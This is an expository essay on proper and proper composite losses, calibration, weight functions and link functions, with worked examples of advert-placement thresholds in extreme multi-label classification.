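# Proper composite losses, calibrated label probabilities and their use in extreme classification

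## Label probabilities and the decisions made from them

In extreme multi-label classification, a model attaches a few labels to an item, choosing from thousands or even millions. Sometimes no label applies. Wydmuch (2025), in *Addressing the long-tail problem in extreme multi-label classification*, names three main uses: tagging documents and media for search, recommending products, and matching adverts to search queries or web pages.

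Suppose an agency has several hundred thousand adverts and can place a few of them on a page about bicycle repair. The page is the item, x, and each advert is a label. Label j applies on a given visit if the visitor clicks advert j. Some visitors click and others don't, so each advert has a true probability of being clicked, given the information about the page available to the model. This is the label probability, η_j(x), or just η when discussing a single label. The agency can't observe η, so a model has to estimate it from records of clicks and non-clicks.

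In practice such records are sparse. Amazon-670K, a standard benchmark for recommending products alongside other products, has 670,091 labels and only 490,449 training items. *The Extreme Classification Repository* (Bhatia, Dahiya and colleagues, 2016) gives averages of 5.45 labels per item and 3.99 training items per label, so an average label applies to about eight items in a million. Other benchmarks have more training items per label (AmazonCat-13K has 13,330 labels and about 449 training items for each), but in all of them the average overstates how many examples a typical label has, because a few popular labels take most of the examples. The remaining labels are called the long tail, and a label with very few positive examples is a tail label. Tail labels can even be lost when the data is split into training and test items. On WikiLSHTC-325K, a random split could lose ninety thousand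 labels from the test set, and the more careful split that the repository adopted still loses forty thousand.

A model can have high precision while ignoring rare labels. In *Generalized test utilities for long-tail performance in extreme multi-label classification*, Schultheis, Kotłowski and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of model twice on AmazonCat-13K, once with every label and once with only the 1,000 most common. Training on only the common labels reduced precision, the share of predicted labels that are correct, from 63.74% to 58.21% for the five highest-ranked labels per item, and did not reduce it for the single top-ranked label. Coverage, the share of labels that the model predicts correctly at least once, fell from 60.88% to 7.52% with five predictions per item. This matters because rare labels are often the useful ones, since a very general tag seldom helps anyone find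 a document.

### From scores to labels in two stages

Most systems of this kind work in two stages. First, a label probability estimator computes an estimate q_j(x) of η_j(x) for each label. It usually does this by computing a real-valued score v and applying an increasing function that maps the score to a number between 0 and 1. Then a decision rule uses the estimates to choose labels. The rule may simply pick the five labels with the largest estimates, since a page often has a fixed number of slots to fill.

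Schultheis and colleagues show that the label probabilities, one number per label, suffice for optimal predictions whenever the measure of quality is a sum of separate terms for each label. This holds even if an item's labels depend on each other, but it assumes that they do not depend on the other items. With m labels, the first stage therefore has m numbers to estimate for each item, while a full description would need a probability for each of the 2^m possible sets of labels.

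The split is also practical because the agency can change the rule without retraining the estimator. Bhatia and colleagues record about 71 hours of training on a single GPU for one model, LightXML, on a dataset with 131,073 labels. Applying a new rule to existing estimates takes very little computation by comparison.

### Loss, risk and regret

To talk about good and bad estimates one needs a penalty. A loss assigns a penalty to each pair of prediction and outcome, and with two outcomes it splits into two partial losses: ℓ_1(q) is the penalty for the estimate q when the label is present, and ℓ_0(q) the penalty when it is absent. If the label is present with probability η, the expected penalty on one item is the conditional risk:

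L(η, q) = η ℓ_1(q) + (1 − η) ℓ_0(q)

The conditional Bayes risk is the lowest value that any q can achieve here. Reid and Williamson (2018), in *Composite Binary Losses*, average both quantities over the distribution of items to get the full risk of a model and the Bayes risk, which is the lowest full risk any model can achieve. Regret is the amount by which a model's full risk exceeds the Bayes risk.

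Squared error makes this concrete. Its partial losses are ℓ_1(q) = (1 − q)² and ℓ_0(q) = q². Take an advert with η = 0.1. An estimate of 0.3 has conditional risk 0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.13. An estimate of 0.1 has conditional risk 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, and no other number does better. The regret of the first estimate is therefore 0.04. The remaining 0.09 is nobody's fault, because one visitor in ten clicks and nothing on the page reveals which one. This is also why the size of a loss means little on its own: a high value can come from a bad model or from unpredictable visitors. (Squared error is a proper loss, meaning that its conditional risk is lowest at q = η for every η.)

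### Where the threshold comes from

The agency needs the estimates to decide whether to place the advert. Suppose each display costs 2 cents and each click is worth 50 cents. With click probability η, a display earns 50η − 2 cents on average, so the advert is worth placing when η is above 0.04.

The general version takes two lines. Let a false positive (predicting a label that does not apply) cost c, let a false negative (leaving out a label that does) cost 1 − c, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Predicting the label has expected cost (1 − η)c, and leaving it out has expected cost η(1 − c). Subtracting the first from the second gives

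η(1 − c) − (1 − η)c = η − c

Predicting the label is right exactly when η exceeds c, and the wrong decision costs |η − c| more than the right one. This difference, the regret of the decision, grows with the distance of η from the threshold c. Scaling the two costs to sum to 1 only changes the unit. For the agency, a false positive wastes 2 cents and a false negative forgoes 48, and dividing both by 50 gives 0.04 and 0.96. Placing an advert with η = 0.03 therefore loses 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 cents per display, while leaving out one with η = 0.5 forgoes 50 × 0.46 = 23 cents.

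Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, uses a cost table with four entries, one for each combination of prediction and truth. The table affects decisions only through the threshold it determines. Elkan objects to counting forgone profit, like the 48 cents above, as a cost. His example is a loan dataset whose table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a defaulter, 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to either correct decision. Refusing any customer moves no money, so sums over this table misstate what the bank gains and loses. Elkan is right about the sums, but the threshold does not change. Counting the forgone profit adds the same amount to the cost of lending and the cost of refusing for every good customer, and that amount cancels when the two are compared.

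Thresholds can be far from one half. Elkan notes that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. Thresholds also vary between decisions. A click on one advert may be worth 50 cents and on another 3 dollars, and fees differ between pages, so the agency needs a different threshold for nearly every pair of advert and page.

One could instead build the threshold into training. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs* (2010) starts from a fixed cost parameter and studies losses that are easier to minimise than the cost-weighted loss itself. A cruder method is to change the mix of training examples. To make a classifier that cuts at one half behave as if it cut at 0.04, one keeps one negative example in 24. Supporters of training for a specific decision argue that every model makes errors, and that a loss designed for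 one decision can push the errors to places where they do no harm. This argument is reasonable for one decision with stable costs, but much weaker for the agency, which would need a new model whenever a price changed. Elkan recommends learning from the training set as it stands and then computing decisions from the estimated probabilities, partly because rebalancing the examples has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. That observation does not automatically hold for the neural networks now common in extreme classification, but the argument from changing prices still applies to them.

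### When the order of the scores is enough

Some decisions don't need probabilities. Suppose the page has exactly k slots and the agency wants as many clicks as possible from them. Wydmuch shows that the expected share of correct labels among the k predicted labels is the sum of their probabilities divided by k, so the best choice is the k labels with the largest η_j(x). This is top-k prediction. Any scores that rank this item's labels correctly lead to the same choice.

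If three adverts have true probabilities 0.06, 0.05 and 0.01 and a model outputs 0.60, 0.50 and 0.10, every estimate is ten times too high. The model still picks the right two adverts to fill two slots, and it would do so even if its estimates were ten times the true probabilities on one page and twice the true probabilities on the next.

If the agency now pays its 2-cent fee for each display, it buys space for the third advert too, because all three estimates clear the threshold of 0.04, and it loses 1.5 cents on average every time. In *Labels in Extremes*, Ullah and Zhang (2024) give this kind of decision as a reason for wanting actual probabilities, since an advertiser needs the chance of success to work out the most it should pay. A system that may return fewer than k labels also needs them. If the best available advert has a probability of 0.01, the slot should stay empty, but you can't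 tell this from a ranking because some advert always comes first.

When labels differ in value, choosing the best one requires accurate ratios between their probabilities, a stronger requirement than correct order but a weaker one than accurate probabilities. Suppose a click on advert A is worth 300 cents and has probability 0.01, while a click on advert B is worth 50 cents and has probability 0.05. A earns 3 cents per display on average and B earns 2.5, so A should win the slot. Multiplying both probability estimates by ten doesn't change the choice, because it multiplies both expected earnings by ten. But if a model estimates A's probability correctly and doubles B's to 0.10, B's expected earnings rise to 5 cents and B wins the slot, even though the two estimates are in the right order.

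An agency with money for a thousand displays of a single advert must choose which pages to show it on, so the estimated probabilities for that label must be comparable across pages. If a distortion varies from page to page but preserves the ranking of adverts within each page, it doesn't affect which adverts fill each page's slots. It can, however, lead the agency to buy displays on the wrong pages.

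### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Decisions that depend on the values of probability estimates naturally require those estimates to be calibrated. An estimator is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that, for example, 70% of the cases given 0.7 are positive. Formally, the probability that the label is present, given that q(x) = p, equals p for every value p that the model outputs. Calibration is a property of one fitted model on one population of items, and it is weaker than accuracy. Ullah and Zhang point out that a model which ignores the item and always returns the label's overall frequency is calibrated but of little use. With such a model, the agency would get the same adverts for the bicycle page as for any other page.

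Papers on loss functions use "calibrated" in a different sense. Reid and Williamson call a loss on probability estimates classification-calibrated at a threshold c if, for every η other than c, the infimum of the conditional risk over estimates at c or on the opposite side of c from η is strictly greater than the conditional Bayes risk. Minimising the conditional risk then puts the estimate on the correct side of c. The definition involves no data or model, and one can check it by hand from the partial losses alone.

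Both senses of "calibration" are in current use. Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, study whether the confidence a text classifier assigns to an individual label, such as a medical code, matches how often that label applies. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026), which has "calibration" in its subtitle, examines whether minimising a substitute loss leads to the best classifier for the original objective.

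A model can be calibrated without being trained on a classification-calibrated loss, and training on such a loss does not guarantee that the model is calibrated. A model that always returns the overall frequency is calibrated whatever loss its makers used, if any. Many extreme classifiers train with binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, which is classification-calibrated at every threshold. Ullah and Zhang found that models trained on this loss were overconfident on some datasets and underconfident on others, although people often expect it to produce calibrated probabilities.

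## Proper losses and why they serve every threshold

It is reasonable to expect good probabilities from binary cross-entropy because it is a proper loss, as is squared error. A loss is proper if its conditional risk L(η, q) is lowest at q = η for every η, so someone who knows the true probability η can do no better than report it. The loss is strictly proper if any other report has a higher expected loss.

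Proper losses come from work on scoring the probabilities that people state. Brier wrote *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) for the US Weather Bureau, when meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to check forecasts and still had not agreed on how to measure their quality. Squared error on a stated probability is now called the Brier score. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (1966), Shuford, Albert and Massengill looked for scoring systems under which a student of any ability gets the highest expected score if and only if the stated probabilities match what the student believes. Leonard Savage worked out the general theory in 1971. In this literature, proper losses are called "proper scoring rules", and the sign is sometimes reversed so that higher scores are better.

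### Squared loss, log loss and absolute error

To test a loss, differentiate the conditional risk with respect to q. For squared loss and log loss (the other name for binary cross-entropy, with ℓ_1(q) = −ln q and ℓ_0(q) = −ln(1 − q)) this takes a line each:

Squared: −2η(1 − q) + 2(1 − η)q = 2(q − η)

Log: −η/q + (1 − η)/(1 − q) = (q − η) / (q(1 − q))

Both slopes are negative when q is below η and positive when q is above η. Each risk therefore falls until q reaches η and rises afterwards, so both losses are strictly proper.

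Absolute error is not a proper loss. Its partial losses are ℓ_1(q) = 1 − q and ℓ_0(q) = q, which give a conditional risk of η + (1 − 2η)q. This is linear in q, so its minimum is at q = 0 if η is below one half and at q = 1 if η is above. For an advert with η = 0.1, the correct estimate of 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.18, while an estimate of 0 has an expected loss of 0.1. In extreme classification nearly every label has a probability below one half for a given item, so a model that minimised absolute error perfectly would return zero almost everywhere.

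This loss differs from the distance |q − η|, which is smallest at q = η but cannot be computed from a click because η is never observed. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, point out that for a fixed q, an expected loss is always linear in η because it averages two fixed penalties. The distance |q − η| is not linear in η, so it cannot be an expected loss.

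Buja and colleagues show that the loss |y − q|^r, where y is 1 or 0, is proper only when r = 2. With r = 3 and η = 0.01, the risk is lowest at q of about 0.09, about nine times the true probability.

The 0-1 loss is 1 when the estimate is on the wrong side of one half and 0 otherwise. The true probability minimises its conditional risk, but so does every other number on the same side of one half. The loss is therefore proper but not strictly proper. The same is true of a loss built around any other single threshold, which, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes, cannot distinguish between two forecasts on the same side. This may not be a defect for an agency with a threshold of 0.04, but it matters once a second agency with a different threshold uses the same estimates.

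### The condition that ties the partial losses together

A proper loss can't have just any pair of partial losses. If the loss is proper and smooth, the slope of the risk is zero at q = η, so η ℓ_1'(η) + (1 − η) ℓ_0'(η) = 0. This holds for every η, so one can write q in place of η and divide by q(1 − q):

−ℓ_1'(q) / (1 − q) = ℓ_0'(q) / q = w(q)

The common value is the weight function, w. Shuford and colleagues found this condition in a slightly different form. Conversely, substituting ℓ_1'(q) = −(1 − q)w(q) and ℓ_0'(q) = q w(q) into the slope of the conditional risk gives (q − η)w(q). If w is never negative, the risk cannot rise as q moves towards η from either side, so the loss is proper. If w is positive almost everywhere, the risk falls strictly and the loss is strictly proper.

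So the penalty for one outcome fixes the penalty for the other, up to a constant. For the cubed error ℓ_1(q) = (1 − q)³, the condition gives w(q) = 3(1 − q), hence ℓ_0'(q) = 3q(1 − q) and ℓ_0(q) = 3q²/2 − q³. That pair is strictly proper, while (1 − q)³ paired with q³ is not. *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026) proves that any penalty for a present label, smooth or not, belongs to some proper loss if it never rises with q and is finite strictly between 0 and 1.

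### Savage's account

Savage's approach starts from the conditional Bayes risk. Write it as H(η). Now hold an estimate q fixed and let η vary. The conditional risk L(η, q) traces a straight line, from ℓ_0(q) at η = 0 to ℓ_1(q) at η = 1. Each q has its own line. When the loss is proper, no line ever dips below H, and the line for q touches H at η = q. A curve that runs along the bottom of a family of straight lines is concave, meaning that it bends downwards. The lines are its tangents:

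L(η, q) = H(q) + (η − q) H'(q)

By Savage's theorem, a loss is proper if and only if H is concave and this formula holds. Any smooth concave H therefore gives a proper loss, with ℓ_1(q) = H(q) + (1 − q)H'(q) and ℓ_0(q) = H(q) − qH'(q).

The weight function is the curvature of H, w(c) = −H''(c). For log loss, H is the entropy −η ln η − (1 − η) ln(1 − η), so w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)). For squared loss, H is η(1 − η), so w is 2 everywhere. Reid and Williamson halve squared loss in their table of weights so that w = 1, with ℓ_1(q) = (1 − q)²/2 and ℓ_0(q) = q²/2. From here on, "squared loss" means this halved version, which also halves the regrets.

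Regret has a simple picture too. It is the height of the tangent at q, read off at η, minus the height of the curve there:

regret(η, q) = H(q) + (η − q) H'(q) − H(η)

This kind of gap between a curve and its tangent is a Bregman divergence. Like a distance, it is zero at q = η and never negative, but overestimating η by some amount usually gives a different value than underestimating it by the same amount.

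When η = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the tangent to each H curve at q is horizontal, because both curves are symmetric about 0.5. The gap is 0.125 − 0.105 = 0.02 for squared loss and 0.6931 − 0.6109 = 0.0823 for log loss. These regrets are correct, but the agency can't yet tell from them what a regret of 0.02 means for its adverts.

### A proper loss as a sum of decision costs

The missing link is a theorem that expresses the loss in terms of decisions. For a threshold c, let ℓ_c be the cost of predicting the label exactly when q is at or above c, with a false positive costing c and a false negative 1 − c, as before. Then every proper loss that charges nothing for a perfect prediction is a weighted sum of these decision costs over all thresholds:

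ℓ(y, q) = ∫₀¹ ℓ_c(y, q) w(c) dc

For smooth losses, the proof follows from the derivative condition. If the label is absent, only thresholds c up to q contribute, and each contributes c w(c), so the integral is ∫₀^q c w(c) dc. Since c w(c) = ℓ_0'(c), this equals ℓ_0(q) − ℓ_0(0), which is ℓ_0(q) because ℓ_0(0) = 0 by assumption. If the label is present, only thresholds above q contribute, and the same step gives ℓ_1(q).

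Squared loss, halved, is the average loss of advertisers whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. For example, 1,000 such advertisers might all rely on the same estimate, q = 0.3. Each scales its two costs to sum to 1, so an advertiser with threshold t loses t if it places an advert and gets no click, and 1 − t if it stays out and misses one. If the visitor does not click, the 300 advertisers with thresholds below 0.3 lose 0.15 each on average, which is 0.045 when averaged over all 1,000, or q²/2. If the visitor does click, the other 700 lose 0.35 each on average, which is 0.245 over all 1,000, or (1 − q)²/2.

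Conversely, any non-negative weight function in the integral produces a proper loss. An advertiser who compares the true probability η with the threshold c makes the best decision, whatever c is, so the estimate q = η minimises every decision cost at once. It therefore also minimises the average cost under any weighting of the advertisers.

Shuford and colleagues studied the smooth case. Schervish (1989) gave the general result in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, a paper about deciding which of two forecasters has done better. The method covers comparisons by any proper score and by any simple problem with two possible decisions. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof for readers in philosophy, where the same mathematics measures how accurate a person's degree of belief is. When a loss has jumps, w is no longer an ordinary function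 and must be able to put positive weight on a single point. For example, the 0-1 loss has all its weight at c = 1/2.

The theorem is also useful when a classifier's estimates are hidden. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) considers the case where one can only ask whether an estimate is at or above a threshold c. The answer is enough to determine ℓ_c. To estimate squared loss, one can draw a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each item, ask whether the estimate reaches it, record the decision cost, and average the costs over all items. The expected value of this average is the true squared loss.

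### Regret at every threshold

Subtracting the best possible risk from both sides of the integral gives the regret. The first section showed that a wrong decision at threshold c costs |η − c| more than the right one. An estimate leads to a wrong decision only if c lies between η and q, because otherwise q and η are on the same side of c and lead to the same choice. So

regret(η, q) = ∫ |η − c| w(c) dc, taken over the thresholds between η and q

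*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) proves this step by step, and Buja and colleagues have it as a corollary.

Suppose again that η = 0.3 and q = 0.5, with thresholds spread evenly. Advertisers with thresholds below 0.3 rightly buy the space, and those with thresholds above 0.5 rightly stay out. The 20% in between buy when they should not. An advertiser at 0.31 loses only 0.01, while one at 0.49 loses 0.19. The average loss among them is 0.1, so the average over everyone is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. This equals the regret of squared loss found earlier from the tangent.

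For log loss the same advertisers make the same mistakes, but each mistake carries the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4.8 at a threshold of 0.3 and 4 at 0.5. The integral comes to

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) − 0.3 ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.2355 − 0.1532 = 0.0823

This is about four times the regret under squared loss, as one would expect from weights of between 4 and 4.8.

The formula shows why one estimate can serve users with different thresholds. A strictly proper loss puts some weight on every interval of thresholds, so its regret is zero only if the estimate is exactly right. An exact estimate leads to the right decision for every advertiser, including those whose prices were unknown when the model was trained. An inexact estimate harms only advertisers whose thresholds lie between it and the truth, and the harm is greatest for thresholds furthest from the truth. The agency with a threshold of 0.04 loses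 nothing when a model returns 0.5 for an advert with η = 0.3, because both values are above its threshold.

For small errors, the formula is approximately ½ w(η)(q − η)². So when q is close to η, all smooth proper losses behave like squared loss and differ only in the weight w(η) applied to the error at each η.

### Which thresholds carry the weight

Choosing a proper loss therefore amounts to choosing w. The table gives the weight functions of four common losses, using Reid and Williamson's scaling, and their values at three thresholds.

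| Loss | ℓ_0(q), label absent | ℓ_1(q), label present | w(c) | at c = 0.5 | at c = 0.04 | at c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if q > ½, else 0 | 1 if q ≤ ½, else 0 | a lump of size 2 at ½ | all of it | 0 | 0 |
| Squared (halved) | q²/2 | (1 − q)²/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log | −ln(1 − q) | −ln q | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 4 | 26 | 1,001 |
| Boosting | 2√(q/(1 − q)) | 2√((1 − q)/q) | 1/(c(1 − c))^(3/2) | 8 | 133 | about 31,700 |

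Boosting adds up many weak classifiers to minimise an exponential loss on the score. Buja and colleagues obtained the last row by converting that score into a probability with a link function.

Multiplying a loss by a constant multiplies w by the same constant and doesn't change which estimate is best, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Log loss has over six times as much weight at 0.04 as at 0.5, and 250 times as much at 0.001. For boosting loss the ratios are about 17 and 4,000.

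These ratios matter in extreme classification because nearly all the probabilities are close to zero. The thresholds are also low, at 0.04 for the agency's 50-cent click and 0.0067 for a click worth 3 dollars. Squared loss spreads its weight evenly across thresholds, so 96% of it falls above 0.04, higher than either advert's threshold. Log loss has more weight between 0.001 and 0.04 (3.7 units) than between 0.04 and 0.5 (3.2 units). Boosting loss has 54 units in the lower range and 9 in the upper.

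Proper losses differ in how heavily they penalise errors on rare labels. Suppose a model estimates 0.01 for an advert with η = 0.001, which is ten times too high, and 0.509 for an advert with η = 0.5. Both estimates are off by 0.009, and squared loss assigns both the same regret, 0.00004. Under log loss the first error has a regret of 0.0067, about 42 times that of the second. Under boosting loss the factor is about 290.

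Squared loss and log loss differ most when a model returns zero for a rare label. Under squared loss the regret is η²/2, or 0.0000005 when η = 0.001, which would barely change an average over hundreds of thousands of labels. Under log loss the regret is infinite, because the weights rise so steeply as c approaches zero that the integral of (η − c)/(c(1 − c)) from 0 to η diverges. An estimator trained on log loss therefore has to avoid estimating exactly zero for any label that sometimes applies.

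This can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A returns 0.01 for the advert with η = 0.001 and is exactly right about the one with η = 0.5, while model B is exactly right about the first advert and returns 0.52 for the second. Summed over the two adverts, A's regret under squared loss is 0.00004 and B's is 0.0002, so A ranks higher. Under log loss, A's regret is 0.0067 and B's is 0.0008, so B ranks higher. Neither ranking is wrong. An advertiser with a threshold of 0.005 loses money only with A, one with a threshold of 0.51 loses money only with B, and the agency at 0.04 does equally well with either. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) makes the same point about methods of combining forecasts, whose ranking can depend on whether one uses the logarithmic or the Brier score.

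The natural response is to choose weights that match the decisions people face, and medical statisticians have taken this furthest. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) replaces the Brier score's constant weight with an asymmetric one that reflects what is known about the costs of treating and not treating. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) uses the same representation and reports a finding by the statistician David Hand about the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Although this measure has no explicit weights, it also amounts to a mixture of decision costs, and an undesirable one, when the classifier is calibrated.

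Buja and colleagues offer a family of weights, w(c) = c^(α−1) (1 − c)^(β−1), that can emphasize low thresholds. Setting α and β both to −1/2 gives boosting loss, both to 0 gives log loss, and both to 1 gives squared loss, up to a constant factor. Large α and β with α/(α + β) = c₀ concentrate the weight near the threshold c₀. An agency could take α = 1 and β = 24, which gives a weighted average threshold of 0.04. This loss is still strictly proper, and 92% of its weight lies below 0.1.

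### When a single model cannot be right everywhere

If a model could reproduce η exactly, the choice of weights w would not matter, since every strictly proper loss has the same minimiser. Real models cannot do this, so they have to compromise between thresholds, and w determines how much each threshold counts. Buja and colleagues express this as an inequality, in which the lowest risk that one model can reach under a proper loss is at least the weighted sum of the lowest risks that separate models, one for each threshold, could reach.

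They illustrate this with an artificial example that Hand and Vinciotti devised in 2003. Items are points in a square, and η depends only on a point's angle as seen from one corner. Every boundary η = c is then a straight line through that corner, each with a different slope. A linear model has parallel boundaries, so it can match any one of these lines but not all of them. Buja and colleagues simulated 4,000 points and fitted a linear model with log loss. Its boundary for a threshold of 0.3 ran roughly parallel to the true boundary for 0.5, so its slope was wrong. When the weights were concentrated around 0.3, the same linear model came close to the true line.

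On real data the gain was smaller. Using records of 724 Pima women, some with diabetes, Buja and colleagues compared ordinary logistic regression with a linear model weighted towards a threshold of 0.9. They fitted each model on 200 random splits and measured its misclassification cost on the held-out fifth. The weighted model was clearly better at a threshold of 0.95, but the evidence that it was better at 0.9 was borderline. At 0.5 it was slightly worse.

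Buja and colleagues argue that a loss with heavy weight near both 0 and 1 can leave a rigid model doing badly at both ends, because the two extremes pull its fit in different directions. This concern applies to log loss and more strongly to boosting loss. They think boosting succeeds despite its loss function, because the models it builds are flexible. For the same reason, they expect special weights to help linear models most and flexible ones much less.

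In extreme classification the upper end is less of a concern, since few labels have probabilities near 1, and heavy weight near zero is roughly what the agency needs. But special weights only address the error that arises when the model is too rigid to follow η. A tail label with four positive examples has a different problem, because four examples determine η poorly under any weight function, and a loss that emphasizes low thresholds will fit the noise in those examples as readily as the true η.

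## Composite losses and the Reid and Williamson characterisation

The proper losses described so far take an estimate q between 0 and 1, but most models do not output one directly. A typical extreme classifier turns the page about bicycle repair into a long list of numbers and stores another list of the same length for each advert. To score an advert, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The score v can be any real number, such as −3.2 or 7.5.

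A link function ψ is an increasing function that maps probabilities to scores, and its inverse ψ⁻¹ turns a score back into an estimate. Cutting scores off at 0 and 1 would also give valid estimates, but training would get no signal about which way to move a score outside that range. Scores of −2 and −20 would both become 0, and a small change in either would leave the loss unchanged. Links avoid this problem, and the most common one is the logit, ψ(q) = ln(q/(1 − q)). Its inverse is the sigmoid, q = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), which turns a score of 0 into 0.5, −3.18 into 0.04 and −6.91 into 0.001. Because the sigmoid is increasing, the agency can compare scores with −3.18 instead of comparing estimates with 0.04.

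Applying a proper loss to q = ψ⁻¹(v) gives a proper composite loss, which is a function of the score v. From here on, ℓ_1(v) and ℓ_0(v) are the partial losses as functions of v, and ℓ_1'(v) and ℓ_0'(v) are their derivatives. People often start instead with a function of the score that trains well, and must then determine whether it is a proper composite loss and, if so, with which link.

### The condition on the partial losses

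Take an item with label probability η. The conditional risk of the score v is

η ℓ_1(v) + (1 − η) ℓ_0(v)

If the loss is proper composite, this risk is lowest at v = ψ(η), so its slope is zero there. At that score q equals η, so one can write q in place of η:

q ℓ_1'(v) + (1 − q) ℓ_0'(v) = 0

Dividing by q(1 − q) shows that −ℓ_1'(v)/(1 − q) and ℓ_0'(v)/q are equal. The chain rule gives their common value. In the previous section, the slope of ℓ_0 with respect to q was q w(q), where w is the weight function. When the score rises by a small amount, q rises by 1/ψ'(q) times that amount, so ℓ_0'(v) = q w(q)/ψ'(q). Altogether:

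−ℓ_1'(v)/(1 − q) = ℓ_0'(v)/q = w(q)/ψ'(q), with q = ψ⁻¹(v)

Reid and Williamson prove that this condition is an exact test. If the link and the partial losses are smooth, the composite loss is proper if and only if the condition holds for some weight function w that is never negative. To see why the condition is enough, substitute it into the slope of the conditional risk, which becomes

(q − η) w(q)/ψ'(q)

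This is negative or zero while q is below η and positive or zero above, so no score does better than ψ(η).

Reid and Williamson write ρ(q) for the ratio w(q)/ψ'(q). The slope of the loss is (q − 1)ρ(q) for a present label and q ρ(q) for an absent one, so a programmer can choose ρ and train by gradient descent without writing down the loss.

### One link for each loss

Solving the first equality for q gives a formula for the link:

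ψ⁻¹(v) = ℓ_0'(v) / (ℓ_0'(v) − ℓ_1'(v))

The two partial losses therefore determine the only conversion from scores to estimates that makes the loss proper. Logistic loss has ℓ_1(v) = ln(1 + e^(−v)) and ℓ_0(v) = ln(1 + e^v). (Reid and Williamson's paper prints it with the sign of v reversed, which would penalise high scores for labels that are present.) The slopes are

ℓ_1'(v) = −1/(1 + e^v) and ℓ_0'(v) = e^v/(1 + e^v)

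The difference ℓ_0'(v) − ℓ_1'(v) is 1, so q = e^v/(1 + e^v), which is the sigmoid. In terms of q, the partial losses are −ln q and −ln(1 − q), so logistic loss on the score is the same as log loss on the sigmoid of the score.

The exponential loss used in boosting has ℓ_1(v) = e^(−v) and ℓ_0(v) = e^v. The formula gives q = e^v/(e^v + e^(−v)) = 1/(1 + e^(−2v)), which is twice as steep at v = 0 as the ordinary sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Suppose the agency trains a model perfectly on exponential loss but converts its scores with the ordinary sigmoid. An advert with η = 0.01 gets the score ½ ln(0.01/0.99) = −2.3, which the ordinary sigmoid turns into 0.09. This is above the threshold of 0.04, so the agency buys the space and loses 1.5 cents on average per display. It would buy space for every advert with a click probability above about 0.0017. It would still rank the adverts correctly, because both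 sigmoids are increasing.

Logistic and exponential loss are both margin losses, meaning that each uses a single function φ for both penalties, with ℓ_1(v) = φ(v) and ℓ_0(v) = φ(−v). The link formula then implies that the scores v and −v convert to probabilities that add up to 1, so the weight function must give c and 1 − c the same weight. This symmetry is of little use in extreme classification, because a margin loss that emphasises thresholds near 0.04 must emphasise thresholds near 0.96 just as much, although few labels reach such probabilities. The weights (1 − c)^23 from the previous section, which suit the agency, are not symmetric, so no margin loss can produce them.

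Some losses have no valid link. Williamson, Vernet and Reid (2016), in *Composite Multiclass Losses*, show that a smooth loss on scores is proper composite if and only if it meets three conditions: ℓ_1 falls as the score rises, ℓ_0 rises, and the ratio of their slopes changes continuously and strictly in one direction. (They assume that the two slopes are never both zero at the same score.) The last condition matters most in practice because it ensures that different scores stand for different probabilities. Their example of a failure is the margin loss φ(v) = 1 − arctan(v − 1)/π, which falls smoothly as the score rises. For this loss, the link formula gives 0.5 at a score of 0, 0.17 at a score of 1, and values that climb back towards 0.5 as the score grows further.

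Under this loss, the conditional risk keeps falling as the score goes to infinity for any η above one half, and as the score goes to minus infinity for any η below it. No finite score is therefore best for any η, and the best score is the same for an advert with η = 0.6 as for one with η = 0.9. The score can still show which side of one half η is on, but no conversion can recover the probability from it.

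### What the link leaves unchanged

The regret of a proper composite loss at the score v is the regret of its proper loss at q = ψ⁻¹(v). The sum over thresholds from the previous section therefore still gives the regret, and two composite losses with the same w and different links assign the same regret to a given estimate. Williamson and colleagues conclude that a designer can treat the proper loss and the link separately. The proper loss determines how much errors matter at each threshold, and the link affects how easy the composite loss is to minimise.

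Williamson and colleagues illustrate the problem of changing the link and the weight function together with an existing family of margin losses, φ(z) = T ln(1 + e^((1 − z)/T)), which has one adjustable number, T. Lowering T concentrates the weight function around one half and also changes the link, so someone who gets better results by tuning T cannot tell which change helped. They suggest keeping the link fixed and varying only the weights.

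This separation holds fully only if the model can set each item's estimate independently. Otherwise the link also affects which estimates the model can produce. A linear model whose scores pass through a sigmoid can produce different sets of estimates from a linear model with another link, so the lowest risk each can reach may differ.

### Calibration at every threshold

The first section defined a loss as classification-calibrated at a given threshold if minimising it puts the estimate on the correct side of that threshold. Calibration at a single threshold is weaker than strict properness, which requires the estimate to equal η. But knowing which side of every threshold η lies on amounts to knowing η, and Reid and Williamson use this to prove that a loss is classification-calibrated at every threshold between 0 and 1 if and only if it is strictly proper.

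Suppose a loss is classification-calibrated at every threshold, and let q be any estimate other than η. Some threshold c lies between q and η, so q is on the wrong side of c and its conditional risk is strictly above the conditional Bayes risk. Therefore only η can reach the minimum. Conversely, suppose the loss is strictly proper. The conditional risk rises as q moves away from η, so the best estimate on the wrong side of c is c itself, which is worse than η.

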